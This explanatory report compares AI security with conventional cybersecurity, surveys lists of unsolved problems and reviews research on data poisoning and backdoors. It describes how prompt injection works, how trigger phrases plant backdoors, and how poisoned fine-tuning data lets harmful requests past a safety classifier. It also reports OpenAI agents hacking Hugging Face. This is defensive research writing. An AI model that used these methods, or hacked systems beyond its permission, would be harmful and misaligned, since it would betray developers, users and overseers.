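# Unsolved problems in securing AI systems and how they differ from conventional cybersecurity

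## What conventional cybersecurity assumes and what an AI system consists of

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. An attacker may tamper with the data from which a model learns, steal the finished model, craft inputs that mislead it, hide instructions in the text it processes, or use its access to email and payments to harm its owner. Under this definition, a wrong delivery date in a chatbot's reply is a security problem only if someone caused it on purpose.

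AI security takes most of its vocabulary and many of its methods from conventional cybersecurity. Some of those methods work on AI systems unchanged, but others depend on properties that ordinary software has, at least roughly, and that a trained model lacks. Nobody has yet found a substitute for several of these properties.

### How conventional security work proceeds

Security work begins with a list of assets, meaning whatever needs protection. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted the harm an intruder can do into three kinds: reading information without permission, changing it without permission, and keeping a rightful user from it. Engineers now call the properties these harms violate confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give an AI example for each: stealing a model's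 weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), and mounting a denial-of-service attack on a data centre. They judge that companies protect availability well, because outages cost revenue, and that integrity gets too little attention.

A threat model states what the defender wants to protect, who might attack it, and what that attacker can see and do. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights; a grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the design; and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

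The threat model also determines how much defence is enough. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That is enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in under half a second. They call the effort an attacker needs the work factor. They add that nobody can calculate it for many protection mechanisms, because attackers get in through implementation errors and no one can say how long it will take to find one.

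The engineer then draws a boundary between the trusted computing base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and everything that might not work correctly. An operating system places the programs it runs outside this boundary, so a program needs permission to open a file. A trusted component called a reference monitor checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, an entry from the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three requirements for a reference monitor: nobody can tamper with it, no request can bypass it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

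The policy should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the whole passenger list. The airline may withhold that power from the reservation agent so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management. The policy should also refuse access by default, because a mistake in a rule that grants access locks out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets the wrong person in, and normal use may never reveal it.

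Engineers then test the software, and they patch it after release. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes what each technique assumes. Code review assumes that a person can read the source closely enough to find the errors, and static analysis assumes that a tool can infer behaviour from the program's text. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, assumes that people can explore the program's behaviour by watching those runs. Formal verification requires someone to state the important properties precisely enough to prove them. Incident response, the work after a break-in, assumes that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

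### The parts of an AI system

Programmers write the instructions in a conventional program, whereas a model is produced by training on data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained mostly on text, much of it from the internet. NIST (2025) warns that attackers can manipulate training data, including this internet text. Manipulating the data to change the trained model's behaviour is called data poisoning.

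Training turns the data into a model. An algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that error. A company can also take somebody else's general model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller collection of its own data.

Training produces numbers called weights, which nobody wrote and which are stored in an ordinary file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this matters for security because a tool can flag a changed line of code, but a poisoned training example becomes part of the learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

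The weights also make it hard to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's old rule that designers should keep only the keys secret and leave the mechanism open so that outsiders can check it. In a model, the weights are the mechanism. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, point out in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that releasing the weights makes strictly stronger attacks possible, since anyone who holds them can efficiently calculate which change to an input will mislead the model. An owner who wants to prevent such attacks has to guard the mechanism itself against theft.

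When someone sends the finished model a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model reads the tokens as one sequence and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any attached document all go into the same sequence. Developers can put markers between them, but the model still processes trusted and untrusted text together, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats as a fundamental vulnerability. It allows prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user or developer.

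The output is also text. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the system picks tokens partly at random. The effect of an output depends on the program around the model, which has faults of its own. Evtimov and colleagues found that the vulnerabilities in the systems they attacked were often in ordinary code that combined the results of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not fix them.

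An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, a browser or a command line. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of a request. An ordinary program runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt. The model then reads the longer prompt and writes its next request, and this repeats until the task is done. For example, to summarize recent mail about an event, the agent searches the mailbox, fetches the messages and writes a file, one call at a time. Every message it fetches goes into the same sequence of tokens as the user's request.

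The parts of an AI system differ so much that they fail in different ways. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), testers of web applications mostly look for well-understood classes of bug, while the fault in an AI system may be a model server that anyone can reach without logging in, a tool description that hides instructions, an agent that reveals its developer's instructions, or a model that gives way to a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden). The open server is a conventional security problem that a competent administrator can fix in an afternoon, but testing for jailbreaks requires the testers to agree first on which answers count as forbidden.

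### Eight assumptions

The conventional procedure rests on eight assumptions, which are easiest to see in ordinary software.

1. An engineer can inspect a component and then sign it. A computer's hardware checks a cryptographic signature on the operating system at start-up and refuses a copy that anyone has altered since the maker approved it.
2. The owner can replace a stolen secret. An administrator who learns that a password has leaked cancels it and issues another, and the thief's copy becomes worthless.
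3. The owner can tell authorised use from theft. A clerk opens a few dozen customer records a day, so an account that copies the whole customer table overnight stands out in the log.
4. A specification says what counts as a violation. If only the payroll office may read salaries, then a successful read by anybody else is a breach.
5. A system can keep instructions apart from data. A web shop sends its database a query with a blank for the customer's name, and the database treats whatever the customer types there as a name and never runs it as a command.
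6. The designer knows a component's task in advance and can therefore fix its access in advance. A torch app for a phone needs the flash and has no use for the address book, so its developer requests the one permission and leaves out the other.
7. Tests and proofs say something about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A proof that a program never writes past the end of its memory buffer covers every possible input, including the ones attackers will think of next year.
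8. Engineers can locate a flaw, patch it and show that it is gone. A programmer finds the line that lacks a length check, adds the check, and reruns the input that used to crash the program.

Ordinary systems don't fully meet these assumptions either. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users obtaining information they had no right to, and concluded that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Attackers can also exploit the limits of inspection. Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration, some four decades ago, that a subverted compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) can plant hostile behaviour in software whose source looks clean. Phishing undermines the third assumption, because once an employee types a password into a fake login page, the thief's sessions look like the employee's.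 Attackers can get around the hardware rule that memory holds either data or executable code, never both, by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contains. Proofs cover only the properties that people specify.

AI systems differ from conventional computer systems partly in degree. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, that the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI tend to be more opaque, more dependent on context, and harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems.

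For a few of the eight, though, "harder" is too weak a word. The database example shows why. Attackers have slipped database commands into web forms for nearly thirty years, a technique called SQL injection after the database language SQL. The attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the fix worked because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token, and he thinks there is a good chance that no equally complete fix will ever exist. Security proofs are another example. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated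 conditions, but NIST finds no comparable proofs for widely used learning algorithms, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

### A support assistant and its threat model

A hypothetical company sells goods online and runs an AI support assistant. It built the assistant by fine-tuning a general language model on old support tickets and connecting it to the support mailbox and to tools that look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. Megas and colleagues list first contact with customers among the everyday business uses of AI. A threat model for the assistant might look like this.

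| Asset | Attacker | Access | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old support tickets | Anyone who writes to support | Own messages, which the company later uses for fine-tuning | Give the assistant a hidden behaviour |
| Model weights | Intruder or dishonest employee | The server that stores the file | Take a private copy |
| The assistant's skill at support work | Competitor posing as a customer | Many queries, and the replies | Train an imitation |
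| Company rules on replies and refunds | Dishonest customer | Own messages to the assistant | Get an answer or a refund that the rules forbid |
| Other customers' order records | Stranger | Mail that the assistant reads | Have the records sent to an outside address |
| The service itself | Saboteur | Mail in large volumes | Delay or stop replies |

Five of the six attackers need only an email address. The one who wants the weights has to get into a server, and this is the only row in which a conventional security engineer would find every part of the attack familiar.

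Drawing the boundary is harder than filling in the table. If the company lets the model decide whether a refund is due, the model acts as the reference monitor, but it is not small and cannot be tested completely. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine such a monitor that correctly refuses improper requests 99% of the time. An attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts were independent, a customer who made 100 improper requests would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

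*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends placing the model outside the trust boundary, as an operating system does with the programs it runs, and having a separate, predictable program check every action. Such a program can confirm that a refund does not exceed the price of the order, but not that the parcel arrived broken, because the only evidence of that is the customer's email. David C would go further and keep privileged tools away from any model that reads mail from strangers, but the company's assistant needs to read such mail and pay refunds to do its job.

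## Which problems researchers and career guides call unsolved

Several groups have listed unsolved problems in AI security, and their lists overlap less than one might expect. Researchers mostly name weaknesses in models and agents. Career guides, which are meant to steer people towards useful jobs, give more weight to the theft of the most capable models and to how to check what a rival's data centre is computing.

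### The lists and their authors

The most detailed research list came from an expert workshop convened by Schmidt Sciences (a research funder), the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) groups the workshop's proposals under three aims: protect agents from outside attackers, protect what users entrust to agents, and protect everyone else from agents built to do harm. Users entrust an agent with a goal as well as data. For example, an agent that compares health insurance plans and overlooks an important clause has done the job badly, but it still has the goal its user gave it. If somebody has set it up to steer every customer towards one plan, that person has compromised the goal, even when a customer would have picked the same plan anyway.

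Nichols and colleagues label each proposal as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need, and warn that the labels are approximate. Of the fifteen proposals under the first aim, nine are engineering needs. These include an identity that other agents can verify, an inventory of an agent's components, and a safe state for an agent to enter when something goes wrong. Five are open problems, including red-teaming and access control. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and few people understand agents' planning and memory well enough to do it skilfully. Access control is difficult because an operating system's rules refer to files, users and ports. Such rules can keep the support assistant out of the payroll folder but cannot be used to determine whether a refund is due.

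Nichols and colleagues expect secret communication, conflicting goals and deception within groups of agents. A jailbreak or piece of poisoned data can also pass from one agent to the next, so testing each agent alone is not enough.

In April 2026 the US National Academies convened specialists in AI and security, at the request of the National Science Foundation, to identify research priorities. The agenda in their *Securing AI Systems* (2026) covers threat models, agents, evaluation methods, and ways to adapt established principles such as least privilege and audit. The organisers did not rank these topics, but they set aside a session to define AI security and distinguish it from cybersecurity and AI safety, so the field's boundaries were evidently still open to debate.

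Practitioners have their own list, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of security risks. The list ranks the risks to applications that use large language models. The current edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

Two current guides are written for people choosing what to work on. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver names five neglected problems. She works at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and presents the shortlist as her own opinion after a "relatively shallow investigation". The other guide is *AI security*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

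| List | Authors | Readers | Criterion | Main items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nichols and colleagues | Three authors, drawing on an expert workshop | The AI security community | Security gaps peculiar to agents | Outside attacks on agents, users' data and goals, malicious agents |
| National Academies | A forum of experts on cyber resilience | Planners of research in universities, industry and government | Topics that need a research agenda | Definitions, threat models, older principles, agents, evaluation |
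| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Hundreds of practitioners | Developers, architects, security teams | How critical a risk is to an application | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency |
| Chaver | One grantmaker | Experienced security and infrastructure engineers, writers of standards, founders | Bearing on global catastrophe, and how few people work on it | Theft and tampering, misuse, compute verification, untrusted AI labour, rogue deployments |
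| 80,000 Hours | Career advisers | People choosing a career, above all those with security experience | Bearing on catastrophe, and shortage of skilled people | Outside attackers, AI that pursues unintended goals, verification of rules |

### What OWASP's incident data changed

OWASP based its earlier rankings on judgement alone. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of these incidents had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full ranking.

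| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text fed to the model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or program from outside is unsafe |
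| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Someone runs up costs, blocks the service or copies the model through mass queries |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The model produces false but believable output |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the developer's instructions or tool descriptions |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that finds documents for the model has flaws |
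| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection keeps first place only because of the vote. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that a ranking by raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger or if victims never found out why their assistant misbehaved. Telling these explanations apart would require counting failed attacks as well as successful ones.

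Misinformation shows the opposite mismatch, since practitioners rank it near the bottom but it ranks near the top by number of incidents. Much of it involves no attack, so it falls outside AI security as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines the term. The count is high partly because OWASP defines the field broadly.

The vote and the incidents are consistent on excessive agency. The support assistant illustrates the risk because it can pay out money on the basis of a stranger's email. Larry Maccherone, a software founder and dissenter quoted by ReversingLabs, argues that an AI system needs a good deal of freedom to find and repair its own flaws, and that restricting it makes it less secure. That argument may apply to a system that maintains software, but a support assistant does not need to repair itself to answer email.

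OWASP's list ranks risks, and a serious risk can have a known remedy. Improper output handling, for example, mostly comes from forgetting to check untrusted text before passing it to another program, a precaution web developers have known about for decades.

### Chaver's five problems

The first problem on Chaver's shortlist is keeping models confidential and intact, which means preventing theft of their weights and sabotage during their development. She splits this problem into two rows in her table of head counts.

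The second is authorisation, which means controlling who may use a powerful model and for what. A developer can check its customers while the model runs on the developer's own servers, but those checks no longer apply once someone steals a copy or the developer publishes the weights. Possible remedies include identity checks for buyers of computing power and chips that enforce rules themselves.

The third problem is compute verification, which would let an outsider confirm what a data centre is doing, such as whether it is training a new model or only running an old one. Two states that agreed to limit training would need this, because neither could otherwise tell whether the other was cheating. The last two problems are how to use the work of an AI system that nobody fully trusts, and how to prevent, detect and respond to "rogue deployments", in which an AI system runs without proper oversight.

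| Problem | Estimated contributors |
| --- | --- |
| Theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | 30–50 |
| Authorisation against misuse | 2–10 |
| Compute verification | 20–30 |
| Untrusted AI labour | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | 1–5 |

The rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, and the midpoint, 119, is close to Chaver's overall figure of about 120. Many of them work on these problems only part of the time, so she puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60. For these estimates, she listed organisations and guessed how many people at each had contributed, and she says she probably missed independent and unpublished work.

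She finds that mid-career security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security are the scarcest, followed by engineers who know the hardware and systems that AI runs on. She also wants people who can write technical standards and people who can found organisations. She finds that, outside the AI companies, policy institutes produce proposals faster than anyone builds what they propose.

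### Why the lists differ

The sources disagree partly because they differ in scope. Chaver leaves out any work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, so her shortlist could not have included making models resist adversarial inputs, however important she thought it. Nichols and colleagues were looking for what is new about agents, so they had less reason to dwell on guarding a large file.

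The lists are also meant to protect different people. OWASP's ranking is for application owners and their customers, so the company with the support assistant can use nearly all of it. Chaver's shortlist is meant to protect the public from what a terrorist or hostile state could do with a far more capable model, and for that purpose a single theft may matter more than thousands of fraudulent refunds. The shortlist offers the company little, because no foreign intelligence service wants its customer-support model.

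The lists contradict each other most directly on red-teaming. Nichols and colleagues call red-teaming agents an open problem and say the skill is rare, while Chaver thinks AI red-teaming has plenty of money and talent and does not recommend it as a top priority. Both can be right, because a field can have plenty of people and still lack a method that works. 80,000 Hours includes red-teaming among the especially valuable skills.

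The two career guides otherwise mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its acknowledgements and two of her employer's staff made an early version of the argument.

### The argument from neglect

Guides of this kind usually judge a problem by its importance, its tractability (how much progress more work would bring) and its neglect (how few people work on it). 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) argues for security careers on all three grounds.

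The main argument for the importance of AI security is that model weights can be stolen. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out that a thief who takes the weights gets the result of an expensive training run for nothing and can then train away whatever made the model safe. Most of the developer's other precautions are therefore only as effective as its protection of the weights.

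On tractability, Karnofsky notes that security is a mature field whose methods people can learn elsewhere and bring to AI. Chaver adds two proposals that were put into practice. RAND's report on protecting weights, which grades defences on a five-level scale, became a voluntary standard that leading AI companies cite in their safety policies. A think tank's proposal for verifying the location of AI chips was included in the US government's AI Action Plan, and the chipmaker Nvidia later developed it as a feature. Their adoption is not yet evidence that anyone can keep out a determined state.

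Chaver's argument relies mostly on neglect, and it has to assume diminishing returns. Suppose that progress in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, *n*. Each newcomer then adds an amount proportional to 1/*n*. If rogue deployments and red-teaming were equally important and equally tractable, someone who joined three people working on rogue deployments would add about 67 times as much as someone who joined 200 people in red-teaming (apparently Chaver's figure for the size of that field).

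The calculation shows why neglect is a persuasive but fragile argument. Chaver's range for rogue deployments is one to five people, so the answer can vary by a factor of five. Very small fields may not follow the formula. If no organisation exists to build a proposed device, the first engineer may spend a year raising money and build nothing, while the twentieth may have a laboratory to work in. Problems can also remain unsolved in crowded fields. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, and prompt injection is still at the top of its list.

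Claims that a field is neglected also go out of date. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reported that they had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success, because good candidates could earn six or seven figures on more prestigious projects. They estimated that work to prevent global catastrophes needed 3 to 15 such experts, and thought it more likely than not that demand would pass 25 within ten years. Chaver's count of 40 to 60 full-time equivalents suggests that the field passed 25 early, although she counts people already working in it, including some who are not security experts, while Zabel and Muehlhauser were forecasting demand for experts.

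Funding has grown even faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The post does not break out the share for security. One grant gives more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on using untrusted AI, an area where Chaver had counted 5 to 15 people. According to the same post, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. An incident like that gives ordinary companies a commercial reason to work on rogue AI, though Chaver thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would.

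Lack of funding is now a poor reason to choose these problems. A better reason is the shortage of people, since Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to carry them out.

### Objections to working on security

Chaver lists four objections to her own advice and calls them reasonable. One is that a superintelligent AI would get past any defence, so people should work only on giving AI the right goals. She thinks security matters most if nobody has managed that by the time AI becomes dangerous. The two positions conflict only if AI goes from dangerous to unstoppable almost at once. Nobody knows how long that will take, but if it takes months or years, defences could hold in the meantime.

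Another objection is that security is hopeless for more ordinary reasons, such as its cost or how easily attackers can persuade people to help them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to Karnofsky that the greatest security effort in history might raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, and a state would pay it. In 80,000 Hours' compilation, Karnofsky replies that difficult operations often fail, that a thief who might get caught has more to lose, and that a few months' delay could leave the thief with an outdated model. This is convincing if the danger is a rival catching up, but less so if the stolen model can already guide someone through building a weapon, because that thief doesn't need the latest version.

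The third objection to Chaver is that other branches of AI safety may be even more neglected and just as important. In response, she offers only a rough chart of the number of researchers in each field, which she doubts is complete.

The last problem is that better security may concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. A company or state whose model nobody can steal keeps its lead, and a rival that cannot copy the model may decide to destroy it. Karnofsky wants people with good values to control the most powerful systems, but strong security protects whoever owns the model, whatever their values.

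### Where different readers might start

OWASP's ranking is most useful to a security engineer whose employer already runs an AI application. Its first practical advice on excessive agency, as Coker summarises it, is to cut the number of tools a model can use, what each tool can do, and the permissions it holds. The career guides are more useful to an engineer who would rather change jobs. Chaver suggests applying to organisations that work on her five problems or talking to Heron, an advisory service for security careers. 80,000 Hours advise experienced people to apply straight away, because they think a security specialist can learn the necessary AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended training first with a top team at a company such as Google or an agency such as the US National Security Agency.

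For machine-learning researchers, the workshop report and the National Academies' agenda are more useful than Chaver's shortlist, which excludes most of their work. Nichols and colleagues mark the proposals that still need research, so those are a sensible place to start. They also record repeated calls for a standard testing environment, which researchers need to compare their results directly.

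According to both career guides, hardware engineers are in short supply. Chaver hopes they will build security mechanisms for data centres and leave new monitoring software to others. 80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers quickly become experts in one narrow subject, such as a single method of hardware verification.

A policy specialist could start at an institute such as RAND, where Chaver sees room for more staff and a need for people who can draft usable standards. She adds that these institutes want a strong technical background in security. People with neither that background nor industry experience have fewer openings, though 80,000 Hours points them to research fellowships and university groups. It also warns everyone entering the field to expect little supervision and to accept that what they build may never get much use.

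## Checking training data for poisoning and backdoors

A company can check a new version of its mail server software before running it. The maker uses a hash function to reduce the file to a short string called a checksum, then signs the checksum with a private key. The customer verifies the signature with the maker's public key and recomputes the checksum, which won't match if even one byte of the file has changed. The signature gives the customer a reason to trust the software because the maker's programmers have reviewed the code and would have rejected a line that sent passwords to an outsider.

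The same signing tools work on training sets and weight files, and companies should use them to detect whether anyone has swapped a file. But a signature proves only where the data came from and that nobody has changed it since. Showing that the data is harmless would require reviewing it, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Part of a model is still ordinary software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they don't help against a backdoor, because the weights contain no malicious code.

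### How a poisoned document creates a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A developer fine-tunes a small model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing is the target behaviour.

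The training algorithm does nothing unusual here. It minimises the loss

L = − Σ log p(y | x) − Σ log p(y* | T + x),

where the first sum runs over clean examples (question x, correct answer y) and the second over poisoned ones (the same kind of question with trigger T in front, and the attacker's answer y*). At each step the algorithm calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly the other way. A step on a poisoned example makes the attacker's answer more likely after the trigger. It also makes that answer a little more likely without the trigger, because the two questions share most of their words, but steps on clean examples undo this. The weights that do well on both sums make the answer depend on the phrase, so the clean examples help confine the backdoor to its trigger.

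In this example, the model follows the user's wrong suggestion on close to 100% of the test questions that contain the trigger phrase. This share is the attack success rate. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so the model looks normal to a tester who doesn't know the phrase.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on backdoors triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation, rather than by a phrase, and other work on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning triggers are especially a problem for anyone who wants to inspect a component and then sign it, because a company could inspect a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on its own data.

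Who can plant a backdoor depends on the stage of training. Pre-training uses text from the web, so anyone who can publish a page could plant one, but it has to survive all the later training. Fine-tuning data comes from employees, contractors and customers. Preference data consists of pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. Developers often train a reward model on these pairs and then train the language model to score well on it. An attacker among the annotators can mark the harmful answer as better whenever the trigger is present.

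### How many documents an attacker needs

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports their estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pre-training dataset.

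It was less clear how much poisoned data an attack needed. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text to attack them. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) would typically train on about 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

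Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, tested the assumption by pre-training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

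The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model. If this holds for even larger models, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, while the number of places to plant a document increases. Carlini's upper estimate for Wikipedia is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

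Filtering is also harder because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents still fails against an attacker who publishes 25,000.

Gibberish is easy to teach a model, though, and does little harm. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training, so they did not show that a pre-training backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

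In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive later training. It was meant to make a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then put each model through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. Many of the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software change saying that a certain folder requires the script. One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in the victim's own request.

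The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability test would not have exposed them.

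These results don't show that 250 documents are also enough to produce dangerous behaviour. A poisoning rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this corpus. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the comparable run at the full 0.1% rate. Each figure comes from one training run, and a run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so the small percentages are noisy. Hu and colleagues also used the same corpus size for every model, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. How the number of documents needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour remains unknown.

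### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pre-training sets, so a person could in principle read all of one. In the Anthropic study *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) considered an insider who can edit the fine-tuning set of a classifier that screens users' requests for dangerous biology. The insider puts a trigger containing a secret password in front of some harmful requests and labels them harmless. About 32 such examples made the classifier let through nearly any harmful request with the password, whether the training set held 8,000 examples or 33,000.

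Developers may check only a random sample, which can easily miss so few examples. Someone who reads 100 of the 33,000 examples has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 32, and someone who reads 1,000 has about a 63% chance. An automated review of all the examples might do better, since this trigger is conspicuous, but Bowers and colleagues did not test one.

The backdoor sometimes made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which might have alerted testers. Adding correctly labelled examples with a slightly wrong password often prevented this, but the insider then needed 256 of them as well as 256 poisoned examples. A classifier trained with Anthropic's internal data let through 67 of 100 test requests when 32 examples were poisoned and all 100 when 128 were, with at most a small loss of robustness. That experiment had one run per setting, and the robustness tests used fixed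 lists of attacks, so human testers who adapt their attacks might have noticed more.

Poisoned data can work without a conspicuous password for a reviewer to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. In one surviving example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." Other models trained on the remaining answers still began to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country.

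None of eleven defences applied to the training data reliably stopped the attack. In one, a judge model received a full description of the attack and removed suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. A version of the attack in which a password switched on the fondness for Britain also survived. This is strong evidence against relying on review of individual examples, although most of the training sets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and a fondness for Britain is a mild behaviour.

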